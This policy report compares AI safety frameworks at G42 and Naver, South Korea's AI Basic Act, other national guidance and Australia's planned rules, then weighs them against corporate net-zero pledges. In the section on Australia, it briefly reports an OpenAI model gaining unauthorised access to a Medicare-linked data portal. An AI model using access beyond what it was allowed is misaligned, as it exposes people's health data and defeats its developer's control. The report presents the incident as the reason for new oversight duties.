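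| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice or automate powerful cyberattacks | Malicious groups, including state-sponsored ones, are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | Resists sophisticated attempts at misuse | Resists concerted attempts with state support to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets |
| 4 | Resists concerted attempts at misuse with state support | Resists concerted attempts with state support to steal weights |

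G42 must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level against theft. These are if-then commitments, firmer than anything in Naver's framework. But the fourth level of theft protection is no stricter than the third, and even leaves out algorithmic secrets. G42 also says it will define more advanced thresholds, which might require level 3, only after a model reaches one of the current ones. The higher levels therefore seem to be mostly placeholders.

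G42's main adaptation lets a smaller developer behind the frontier avoid repeating expensive tests. G42 first runs its model on public benchmarks relevant to a danger. If the model scores lower than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. The method will become less useful over time, because the leading companies can no longer rule out dangerous biological abilities in their newest models, so G42 has to compare its models with older ones. A benchmark could also miss a specialised skill.

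Other changes are more local. G42 may test a model in Arabic or Hindi if the company built it for that language. Safeguards trained mostly on English may work less well in other languages. G42's second level of protection against misuse also covers fraud and misinformation, which most frameworks leave to ordinary content policies.

G42 promised slightly more in its announcement than in the framework. In the announcement, G42 (2025) said its thresholds would assess the risks of autonomous decision-making, but its summary lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition. G42 also announced annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", but in the framework passage that METR quotes, it promises an external review of whether the framework is adequate, which would not necessarily show whether G42 had followed it.

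### Motives on record and motives inferred

| Company | Documented reason | Inferred reason |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, 2024 | To address public concern about AI safety | Its own government had just co-hosted the summit; a framework could help it develop national AI models with other countries |
| Naver, 2026 | The AI Basic Act, services that combine models, and its business strategy | Catastrophic risks seemed remote from its products |
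| Samsung | Privacy, reliability and users' trust in its devices; a pledge made in Seoul | Models small enough for a phone pose little catastrophic risk |
| G42 | The Seoul commitments and the Bletchley declaration | Access to American chips and partners |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None published | It releases open weights, which are hard to protect once they are public |

The argument about chips is plausible but circumstantial. In early 2025 the United States required licences for exports of its most advanced chips to the Emirates. G42 mentioned its partnerships with Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm in its announcement, and later launched the Stargate UAE project with OpenAI, NVIDIA and others. A company that needs the trust of American suppliers and officials benefits from a policy they will recognise, especially one that promises protection against theft. But G42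 does not say that the framework helped it get chips, and the help it received from METR and SaferAI explains the resemblance at least as well.

Pressure from the Emirati government alone is unlikely to explain why G42 has a framework, because the Technology Innovation Institute, another Emirati organisation, backed by the state, was still on METR's list of signatories without one. G42's commercial ties to American companies may explain some of the difference, but this is a guess, since the institute has given no reason for its delay.

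### Naver and G42 side by side

| | Naver | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | Models in 2024, services in 2026 | Models |
| When it tests | Every three months or at a sixfold increase (2024); before and after launch, with no fixed interval (2026) | Throughout a model's life, with in-depth tests if benchmarks cannot rule out danger |
| Firmest promise | Not to deploy high-risk special-purpose systems (2024) | To pause development if security falls short |
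| Who is responsible | The board; Song Dae-seop leads safety policy | A governance board of four named officers, including Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer |
| Outside checks | Advice from independent experts | A yearly external review |
| Public evidence | Korean safety datasets, a public red-teaming event and progress reports | A leaderboard of model risks; a promised yearly transparency report |
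| Revisions | Version 2.0 in July 2026 | None in METR's index by December 2025 |

Naver's looser policy may suit a company whose main risks come from putting AI into services used by tens of millions of people. G42's thresholds would do little to make a shopping assistant safer. But Naver calls HyperCLOVA X a frontier model, which weakens its best excuse for leaving such thresholds out. A company that advertises its model this way should be able to say which dangerous abilities it would not accept.

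G42 has made stronger promises, but they require little of the company while its models stay below the thresholds, and because of the shortcut, many of those models will probably never need in-depth tests. Together with the framework, G42 launched its X-Risks Leaderboard, which measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. This is a good sign because it shows that somebody is running tests, though it doesn't show that the results affect a release.

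G42 scheduled the final phase of its rollout to begin in February 2026, with the first yearly review and transparency report due at about the same time. To be convincing, both documents would need to list the outside models G42 used for comparison, the scores, and who approved each release.

### Other Korean developers

METR's December 2025 index has no entry for LG, SK Telecom, Kakao or KT. This is only weak evidence about their safety policies, because every company in the index signed the Seoul commitments and none of these four did. LG's research arm at least belongs to the same professional network as the companies with frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists LG AI Research, Naver and G42 among its industry reviewers.

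The AI Basic Act gives all four companies a reason to document how they manage risk, whether or not they made international commitments. If they follow Naver's example, they will probably organise their policies around services and the law's high-impact fields. South Korea could then have more published AI safety policies but fewer that specify when a company would withhold a dangerous model.

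## Safety framework ideas in government guidance outside the United States, the EU and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies with very large AI systems to assess and reduce their risks, and Australia is planning a similar law. Britain, Japan, Singapore and India rely on voluntary guidance. All of these governments have taken up some form of incident reporting, and several recommend tests for dangerous capabilities. Capability thresholds are much less common, and only the British guidance contains the full logic of an if-then commitment. None of these countries yet has a law that requires companies to publish a safety framework.

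The table compares the main official texts. Australia is missing because it had announced its plans but not settled the details by mid-November 2026.

| Country and text | Threshold | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safeguards tied to results | Published company policy | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, its decree and a draft notice of 2026 | 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | General risk assessment required | Company must reduce the risks it finds; no stated point at which it must stop | No; results go to the science minister | Monitoring and response required; the draft sets deadlines from 24 hours |
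| Britain: *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), voluntary | Risk thresholds that companies set in advance | Recommended | Recommended, including preparations to pause | Requested by the technology secretary in 2023 | Recommended for vulnerabilities |
| Japan: AI Guidelines for Business (2024), voluntary | None | Recommended for advanced AI, following a G7 code | General advice to reduce risks | Recommended | Recommended |
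| Singapore: Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024), voluntary | None | Named as a subject for research | None | Disclosure about models, not about future decisions | Recommended |
| India: AI Governance Guidelines (2025), voluntary | None | No specific tests | Voluntary measures | Transparency reports recommended | National database proposed |

### South Korea's duty for very large models

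The Korean Act has separate rules for "high-impact" and "high-performance" AI. High-impact AI could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in a listed field, such as drinking water, medical devices or loan assessments, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). High-performance AI is the decree's term for systems above a computing threshold. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be both and fall under both sets of rules.

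The duty closest to a safety framework is in Article 32, which covers only high-performance AI. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister of science and ICT. Kim (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists three conditions in the decree, all of which a system must meet:

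- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than twice the EU's threshold and about a quarter of South Korea's.

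South Korea's science ministry said it had considered foreign rules, including the American 10²⁶ standard, when it chose the law's computation threshold. This is unusually good evidence that the idea spread from one government to another, because 10²⁶ is an arbitrary figure and the ministry named its source. The first company frameworks used multiples of effective compute to decide when to test again, whereas South Korea uses a fixed total to decide whom the law covers. A fixed total is easier to check but doesn't account for better training methods, so a company could build an equally dangerous model with less computation and stay outside the law.

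A commentary published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the ministry used the decree to narrow the law's scope. CSIS found so few known models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that Article 32 probably applied to only a few developers worldwide, and perhaps to none in South Korea.

Korean companies are more likely to be subject to the rules on high-impact AI, which helps explain Naver's shift from models to services in 2026. The law may therefore have led Naver away from the model-based design that South Korea had promoted at the Seoul summit.

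### A draft that left basic questions open

Article 32 leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice, which was still a draft in August 2026. According to comments to the ministry from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the draft would require a company to report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. The company would then have seven days from that report to describe its first response, and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage and how it will prevent a repeat.

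The first deadline is stricter than most foreign ones. New York allows 72 hours. California allows 15 days, but also requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The Korean draft defines risk as the likelihood and severity of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights. This is closer to established risk management than to most company frameworks. The definition could cover a model that invades people's privacy as well as a dangerous biological model. The alliance warns that companies might assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. That is a reasonable objection to a vague definition, though the alliance also wanted the ministry to postpone the whole notice.

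Its objection about modified models is stronger. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 10²⁵ by training it further. The total reaches 10²⁶. If the other two conditions are met and the change counts as substantial, a term the draft does not define, the second company takes on every duty in Article 32, even though it may know nothing about the original training data or test results. The first company has that information but has none of these duties, because its own model was below the threshold.

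It is also unclear whether the Korean duty applies to a model or to a complete system built on it. Under its own framework, a company usually tests a model once, before other businesses build products with it. If the duty applies to systems, hundreds of products built on one model could each need a separate assessment. A ministry working group set up in March 2026 was expected to consider this question, the computing threshold and the division of duties between companies.

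### The first year of enforcement

The Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called the legal safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That claim is hard to defend, because the EU's duties for the most capable models had applied since August 2025 and California's law had taken effect three weeks before South Korea's.

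The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that Amazon Web Services considers this preference for guidance over punishment an example for other countries, although the company has an obvious reason to favor lenient enforcement because the law regulates it.

The penalties are also small. A company that violates Article 32 can be fined only if it ignores an order from the minister to stop or correct the violation, and the fine is at most 30 million won (about $20,000). There is no public sign that the ministry has issued such an order.

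Most of the practical difficulty has been with other parts of the Act. Cho (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries by late September, 212 of them (46%) about transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content. In November a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee complained that it was still unclear who owed which duties, and that there were too few procedures for assigning blame when an AI system causes an accident while acting on its own (Kim, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

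The ministry's spending plans also put safety well behind growth. It planned to spend over 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027, and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust. Park (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, puts the ratio at 224 to 1. This exaggerates the difference in priorities, because data centres cost far more than safety researchers, but the small safety budget still limits how many company reports the government could check properly.

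### Britain, Japan, Singapore and India

Britain's guidance draws on work by METR and Anthropic, so it is unsurprisingly the closest to a company framework. Companies have no legal duty to follow it. In July 2024 the Labour government promised a law on developers of the most powerful models, but none is in force. The country's AI Security Institute has deep technical expertise but relies on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

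Japan asks businesses to cooperate with the government under a 2025 AI law that contains no fines. In its more detailed AI Guidelines for Business, it asks developers of advanced systems to follow a G7 code that covers weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide is broader, covering ten subjects that include privacy, fairness and data quality, with information useful to terrorists as one kind of harmful output. The institute's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) gives prominence to evaluation guides, international standards and checks on conformity with them, which suggests that Japan treats safety partly as a matter of product quality.

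Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI mentions tests for dangerous abilities such as autonomous replication in a section on research, while its advice to companies is mostly about disclosure, testing and incident reporting. It compares disclosure to food labels, which describe a finished product rather than what a company will do about future ones. In January 2026 Singapore added a framework for AI agents, which recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data before deployment and making people accountable for the agent. These measures could prevent some of the same accidents as a capability threshold, but they depend on what a business lets the agent do rather than on how capable the underlying model is.

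India's guidelines, published in November 2025, list loss of control among the risks of AI, alongside malicious use and discrimination. They recommend voluntary measures and state that a separate AI law is not needed at present. They also propose a national incident database and call for companies to publish transparency reports about risks in the Indian context. The guidelines do not require developers to test for loss of control or to hold back a model that fails such a test.

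India and South Korea show that whether a government mentions frontier risk is a poor guide to how much it requires. India mentions loss of control but creates no duty to act on it. South Korea's Article 32 mentions no catastrophic scenario, but it requires a company above the threshold to assess and reduce its risks and to report to a minister, who can order it to correct a violation.

### Australia's plan after the Medicare incident

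Australia is moving from voluntary advice to law because an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI reported the incident in September. The government then ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation was to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, where a system acts against its developer's intentions.

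On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new regulator and duties for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly. They would also have to make ongoing disclosures about their safety and security frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. Of the plans in this group of countries, this one comes closest to making company frameworks a legal requirement.

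The independent evaluations would go further than California's law, which only requires companies to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. However, the government has yet to decide the scope and timetable, and a threshold as high as South Korea's would leave out many capable models. The incident explains why Australia acted in 2026, but not why it chose this remedy, since it could have strengthened its cybersecurity rules instead. The American and European laws already in force probably contributed to the government's interest in framework disclosures.

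### Similar words with older roots

Much of this guidance would exist even if no company had ever written a safety framework. Singapore published its first model framework for AI governance in 2019, the same year that Japan adopted principles for human-centred AI. Both already covered fairness, transparency and accountability. Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, whose measures include keeping a database of incidents, came out in September 2023, only about a week after Anthropic's policy, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to that policy.

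South Korea's law has similarly mixed origins. The contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) puts the duty for very large models in a chapter called "Ensuring AI ethics and trustworthiness", alongside articles on ethics principles and ethics committees. The government issued a new set of principles in August 2026, with a preface that discusses overreliance on AI, payment for creative work, jobs, disinformation and the environment. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) describes three core values and seven guidelines, none with legal force.

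National strategies show how common this older language is. In an August study, Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded the goals, approaches and principles in 74 national AI strategies:

| Element | Strategies, out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
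| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Fewer than 30 of the strategies focused on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin call this "divergence within convergence", because governments share broad language but differ on how to put it into practice. This resembles the finding that company frameworks share an outline but make very different commitments.

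The resemblance cannot show that one caused the other. By the study's count, 51 of the 74 strategies came out between 2017 and 2022, before any company had a safety framework. The codes record only whether an idea is present, so a passing mention of ethics counts as much as a detailed plan. None of the codes covers capability thresholds or safety frameworks, though Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding such codes in future work. They left out 11 strategies that were not in English. They also counted how often each idea appeared each year without adjusting for the number of strategies, which ranged from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019, so a rising count could mean only that more governments published that year.

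Faveri and Bhasin found that African national strategies matched the African Union's regional strategy more closely than European or Nordic-Baltic strategies matched their own regional strategies. They suggest that governments with little expertise may have used the regional text as a template, but they did not test this explanation, and they say the causes of convergence remain underexplored. Small AI companies may have used METR's advice in a similar way.

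### What travelled through international bodies

The G7 agreed on its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Under the code, companies should test for dangerous capabilities, report incidents and disclose their risk management policies. Its list of dangers closely follows the one in the White House commitments of July 2023, including the idea that AI could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons development. Japan's advice on frontier risks came from the G7 code, so it probably derives more from the White House commitments than from Anthropic's policy.

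The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting process for the code in February 2025. Twenty organisations published answers in the first round that April, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies. All were asked how they identify risks, manage incidents and govern their work, which makes their answers easier to compare. But a company can complete the questions without setting a capability threshold, and the OECD does not audit the answers. The OECD has since linked the code to its due diligence guidance for responsible business, which belongs to an older tradition of expecting companies to identify and address the harm they cause.

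Governments came closer to the central idea of safety frameworks at Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. The agreement was separate from the companies' pledge, and its signatories included Britain, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and India. Proposals were due before the Paris summit, but the summit produced no shared thresholds. The governments had a much harder task than the companies because they had to agree with one another, while each company could meet its pledge's deadline on its own.

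The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, has been better at spreading test methods. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia were among its ten founding members. Members have jointly tested models in several languages and studied how agents handle fraud, private data and cyberattacks. These joint tests help governments get comparable results, but each government still decides how to respond to a bad result.

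The *International AI Safety Report* similarly spreads information about company frameworks. Experts nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations advise on it, so its description of the frameworks has reached officials in many countries. The report makes no policy recommendations, and there is no clear case of a government adopting a threshold because of it, though such influence would be hard to detect.

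The EU's code of practice has reached South Korea more directly. In July 2026 the country's AI Safety Institute published a Korean guide to the code, announced in *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026). The institute explains that the code is voluntary, but that developers who do not use it may find it harder to prove they comply with the AI Act. Korean companies that want to sell advanced models in Europe now have official help in Korean with a code that requires measurable risk tiers, which South Korea's own law does not require.

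## What corporate net-zero pledges show about promises that spread quickly

Company pledges to reach net-zero emissions spread through many of the same channels as safety frameworks, and they are old enough for researchers to have measured their effects. The companies promise that by some year, usually 2050, they will remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as they still emit. Most of the world's largest companies now have a pledge, and most of those have not dropped it despite a political backlash. But few pledges are detailed, and there is little evidence so far that they lead companies to cut emissions much faster.

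### How the pledges spread

Net-zero targets hardly existed before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, according to Hale (2023). They spread quickly after 2018, when the UN's climate science panel found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero by about mid-century. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, tracked nearly 2,000 large companies and found that the number with a long-term pledge rose from 34 in 2019 to 1,276 in 2024. Microsoft acted fairly early, promising in 2020 to become carbon negative (removing more carbon than it emits) by 2030.

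The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) gave companies a template for setting targets and validated the targets they submitted. A company first commits to setting a target, then has 24 months to submit one, which the SBTi checks against its published standard. METR also gave AI companies templates, but it does not approve or reject the frameworks they write.

The pressure to make net-zero pledges came from summits and investors. The UN ran the Race to Zero campaign, and banks and asset managers formed alliances whose members promised to align their lending and investments with net zero. *The net zero wave* (Green, Hale and Arceo, 2024) tracked the pledges of countries and the largest listed companies from 2015 to 2023 and found that adoption closely followed these international efforts. On average, companies pledged before countries did, just as AI companies wrote safety frameworks before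 any law required one.

Green and colleagues also found no significant differences between industries in when companies pledged or how robust their pledges were. If companies had pledged mainly because cutting emissions had become practical, we would expect software companies to have pledged well before steelmakers. Outside pressure and imitation fit the finding better. A study of the language companies use about net zero, described in the University of Birmingham's *Net zero pledges*, similarly attributes adoption to legal mandates, peer imitation and social expectations. These are close to DiMaggio and Powell's three processes.

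| Year | Large listed companies with a net-zero or similar target | Companies with an SBTi target or commitment, end of year | Companies with a net-zero target validated by the SBTi, end of year unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | n/a | 116 | n/a |
| 2020 | 417 (December) | 1,106 | n/a |
| 2022 | 702 (June) | 4,230 | n/a |
| 2023 | 1,000 (November) | 6,957 | 583 |
| 2024 | 1,144 | 9,875 | 1,441 |
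| 2025 | 1,245 (September) | 12,353 | 2,325 |
| 2026 | 1,246 (November) | n/a | More than 2,600 (July) |

The counts of listed companies come from Net Zero Tracker, a research consortium that follows about 2,000 of the world's largest. Sustainable Investor's *"Significant Share" of Firms Lacking Emission Reduction Targets* gives the 2022 figure, and Net Zero Tracker (2023) announced the thousandth target. *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (Straub, Smit and colleagues, 2025) gives the next two counts, and *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (Net Zero Tracker, 2026) gives the latest. The SBTi figures up to 2025 are the initiative's own (SBTi, 2026), and the July 2026 figure is from *The new SBTi Net Zero Standard raises the floor* (Hans, 2026).

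Net-zero pledges have stopped spreading among the largest companies, at 64% of those Net Zero Tracker follows. But the number of companies with SBTi-validated targets grew by 46% in 2025, from 2,936 to 4,299, excluding small and medium-sized businesses and financial institutions. More than half of those 4,299 companies must be outside Net Zero Tracker's list, which has only about 2,000 companies. Take-up varies a lot by country, as it did with the Seoul commitments. At the end of 2025, 70% of the companies in France's CAC 40 share index had SBTi targets, compared with 4% in China's CSI 300.

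### Common targets, thin plans

Net Zero Tracker checks pledges against seven minimum criteria. According to Straub and colleagues, it looks for things like interim targets, coverage of all emissions, openness about the use of carbon credits, and regular progress reports. In September 2025, only 90 of the 1,245 companies with targets (7%) met the minimum criteria. By November 2026, the share had risen to 11%, and 78% of the companies had some plan for reaching their target, up from 69%.

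This looks much like the difference between METR's checklist and SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, where most companies had the outline but few had firm detail. But the pledges improved after they spread, which we would not expect if adoption were purely ceremonial. Green and colleagues found that more companies were setting interim targets and counting supply-chain emissions, though there was no similar progress on limiting the use of offsets.

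A pledge can also promise much less than its name suggests. The NewClimate Institute and Carbon Market Watch, which scrutinise corporate climate claims, analysed the net-zero strategies of 24 very large companies. They calculated that the strategies would together cut emissions by little more than a third, according to Clean Energy Wire.

Companies' long-term promises have improved the most. According to LSE, whose TPI Centre assessed more than 550 companies, the share whose 2050 plans align with the 1.5°C goal has risen from 9% to 30% since 2020. About three-quarters of companies still fall short of the Paris goals in the near and medium term, up to 2035. Most executives who set a 2050 target will have retired by then, so they risk little by setting one.

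### Removals, departures and quiet changes

In March 2024 the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) began publicly marking companies that had committed to a net-zero target but not submitted one in time. Until early 2023 it had removed lapsed commitments without announcing it. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* reports that 239 companies lost their net-zero commitments, including Microsoft, Unilever, Diageo and Procter & Gamble. Scope 3 emissions come from a company's suppliers and customers, so the company cannot directly control them.

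Nearly 60% of the 239 companies had near-term targets in place, so losing the commitment did not mean that a company had given up on climate action. Microsoft said in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that its goals were unchanged and that it still had a near-term target validated by the SBTi. Others had sought approval elsewhere. The French retailer Carrefour told Reccessary, in *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*, that a different initiative had validated its plans. However, Carrefour's net-zero commitment leaves out supply-chain emissions and might not pass the SBTi's test.

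The alliances did worse than the individual pledges. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance started in 2021 under the UN's environment programme and had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Banks began to leave after Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, first in the United States, then in Canada and then elsewhere. HSBC and Barclays eventually left too. Some American lawmakers were alleging that membership broke antitrust law.

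In August 2025 the alliance's leaders asked the remaining members to vote on replacing it with guidance that required no membership (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October. Its guidance on setting targets is still available (Insurance Journal, 2025). The equivalent group for asset managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock left (ESG Dive, 2025). It relaunched in February 2026 with weaker climate targets, according to Gratton (2026).

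The banks' own policies weakened over the same period. Sustainability Online's *Banks scaling back net-zero and climate commitments* (2026) summarises a TPI Centre study of 36 of the world's largest banks, which found that they had reduced their ambition over the previous three years. None had set a new target in 2026 for 2030 or earlier. The alliance was still running for part of those three years, so its closure does not account for the decline, and the same politics probably caused both.

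Most companies outside finance and oil have kept their headline net-zero target, and Straub and colleagues call the retreats by banks and by BP, Shell and Equinor outliers. But a company can keep its headline target while weakening the details. Net Zero Tracker examined the 50 largest listed companies in 2026 and found that more were weakening or dropping emissions targets than strengthening them. Some had relaxed their milestones or narrowed the emissions they counted, and others had begun describing their commitments as aspirations.

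A total can hide such changes, as it did in the food industry. The 30 largest food and agriculture companies had 104 climate targets in January 2025 and 106 in July. In those six months they dropped ten targets due before 2030 and added none, while they added fifteen for 2050 and dropped three. Straub and colleagues suggest that some companies may have been giving up short-term goals that were never credible, which would make their pledges more honest. Net Zero Tracker also warns that apparent backtracking is sometimes a new definition or a corrected record.

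### Whether pledging companies cut their emissions

Simply comparing companies with and without pledges would be misleading, because companies that were already managing their emissions well, or already cutting them, may be more likely to pledge. The comparison would then credit the pledges with reductions that would have happened anyway.

Dietz and Hastreiter found clear signs of self-selection among companies that made pledges. They counted how many of 13 climate management practices each company had, such as board oversight or an internal carbon price. Within an industry, each extra practice raised a company's chance of making a pledge in the following year by about 2.7 percentage points. Falling emissions were a much weaker predictor. In their model of changes within a company, a 10% cut in emissions at constant revenue corresponds to an increase of only about 0.1 percentage points.

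To separate the pledge from the kind of company that makes one, they paired companies that pledged with companies that had not yet done so but were similar in size, emissions, management quality, region and industry. This left 906 companies. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is:

effect = (*P*after − *P*before) − (*C*after − *C*before)

*P* is the average emissions of the companies that pledged, and *C* is the average for the comparison group. The second bracket matters because emissions fell by roughly 7% on average between 2019 and 2023 across about 1,600 companies, some with pledges and some without. A pledging company that cut its emissions by 7% was therefore about average.

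Dietz and Hastreiter found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts after a pledge. Most of their estimates pointed towards lower emissions but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Their emissions data end in 2023, only a few years after most of the pledges, which is too soon for a steelmaker, for example, to have replaced its furnaces. They found better evidence that companies changed their management practices, especially demanding ones such as planning for different climate scenarios. These changes often began shortly before the pledge and were clearest among early adopters, which resembles what Westphal and colleagues found in hospitals.

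Dietz and Hastreiter report that earlier research reached similar conclusions. Ioannou and colleagues (2016) and Dahlmann and colleagues (2019) studied mostly shorter-term targets and found that having a target explained little by itself, but its design mattered. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2025) and others compared companies with and without SBTi targets over time. They found strong self-selection and limited average effects in the short term.

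The comparison might understate the effect of pledges. Companies without a pledge also adopted basic practices such as disclosure and board oversight, so the two groups grew more alike (Grantham Research Institute's *Corporate net zero targets*). If they did so because pledging companies had made these practices normal, the comparison would not capture that part of the pledges' effect. A study of safety frameworks would have the same problem with companies such as Tencent and Moonshot, which have adopted some safety practices without a framework.

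Investors' reactions give some idea of which promises are serious. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) identified 2,417 announcements of emissions targets and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut emissions more. Investors apparently saw a credible target as a cost. Companies set such targets anyway partly because they expected to benefit once climate regulation arrived and because some executives' pay depended on sustainability goals.

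### What became of the targets for 2020

Most net-zero pledges will not come due for decades, but many companies had older emissions targets that ended in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025, *Nature Climate Change*) traced the outcomes of such targets at 1,041 companies. Each target had run for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

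| Outcome | Companies | Share | With media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Disappeared: the company never reported the result | 320 | 31% | 0 |

The study has no comparison group of companies without targets, so the 61% is not evidence that targets caused cuts. It does show how a target can lapse unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues used published data to calculate results for the silent companies that had set targets for total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed them. Some of the others had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair stopped mentioning its 2020 target in its financial statements and announced new ones for 2025 and 2045.

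Companies faced almost no penalty for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues compared them with companies that succeeded, before and after the results came out, and found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when the companies first announced the targets, so a company could benefit from a target it later missed.

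FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, the three companies whose failures reached the news, had all admitted those failures in their own reports. After articles with the failure in the headline, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2% relative to the change expected from the market's movement. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that publicity can hurt companies, and that it hurts those that admit failure. Of the 78 companies that missed their targets and whose sustainability reports the researchers found, only 26 had acknowledged the miss.

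Requiring disclosure may not solve this, since targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental reporting. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may decide they are better off dropping a target than missing it, although the difference may instead arise because companies elsewhere reported their successes less accurately.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

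Emissions have a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, so Jiang and colleagues could work out whether a company had missed its target even if it never reported the outcome. Nobody could do the same for OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Emissions accounts are less reliable than financial ones because data providers have to estimate many of the figures, especially for supply chains. They are still far better than anything available for catastrophic AI risk, where even specialists disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

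A net-zero pledge also has a deadline, whereas an if-then commitment applies only once a model reaches a threshold. In principle, a company could avoid failing its framework by never declaring a threshold crossed, but AI companies have reached their thresholds quickly. Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards twenty months after publishing its first policy, so its promises were tested much sooner than a pledge for 2050 will be. At that pace, the five-year milestones that are normal in climate policy would be nearly useless for AI.

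Because there are so few AI developers, their safety frameworks are harder to study statistically but easier to monitor. Dietz and Hastreiter matched hundreds of companies with similar ones, but nobody could match the thirteen AI companies that have frameworks with similar companies that lack them. A few watchdogs can, however, read every framework closely. The press missed 85 of 88 failed climate targets, but it reported the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's February 2026 launch within five days.

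The largest difference between net-zero pledges and AI safety frameworks is how much one company can achieve alone. Cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide helps the climate whatever a company's competitors do, but a pause by one AI developer may achieve little by itself. A competitor clause is therefore easier to defend in AI than it would be in climate policy. Partial failure could also do more harm in AI. The climate gets a good part of the benefit if 61% of companies meet their emissions targets, whereas if the same share of AI developers kept a promise to contain a catastrophically dangerous model, the others could still cause the catastrophe.

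### Lessons that carry over

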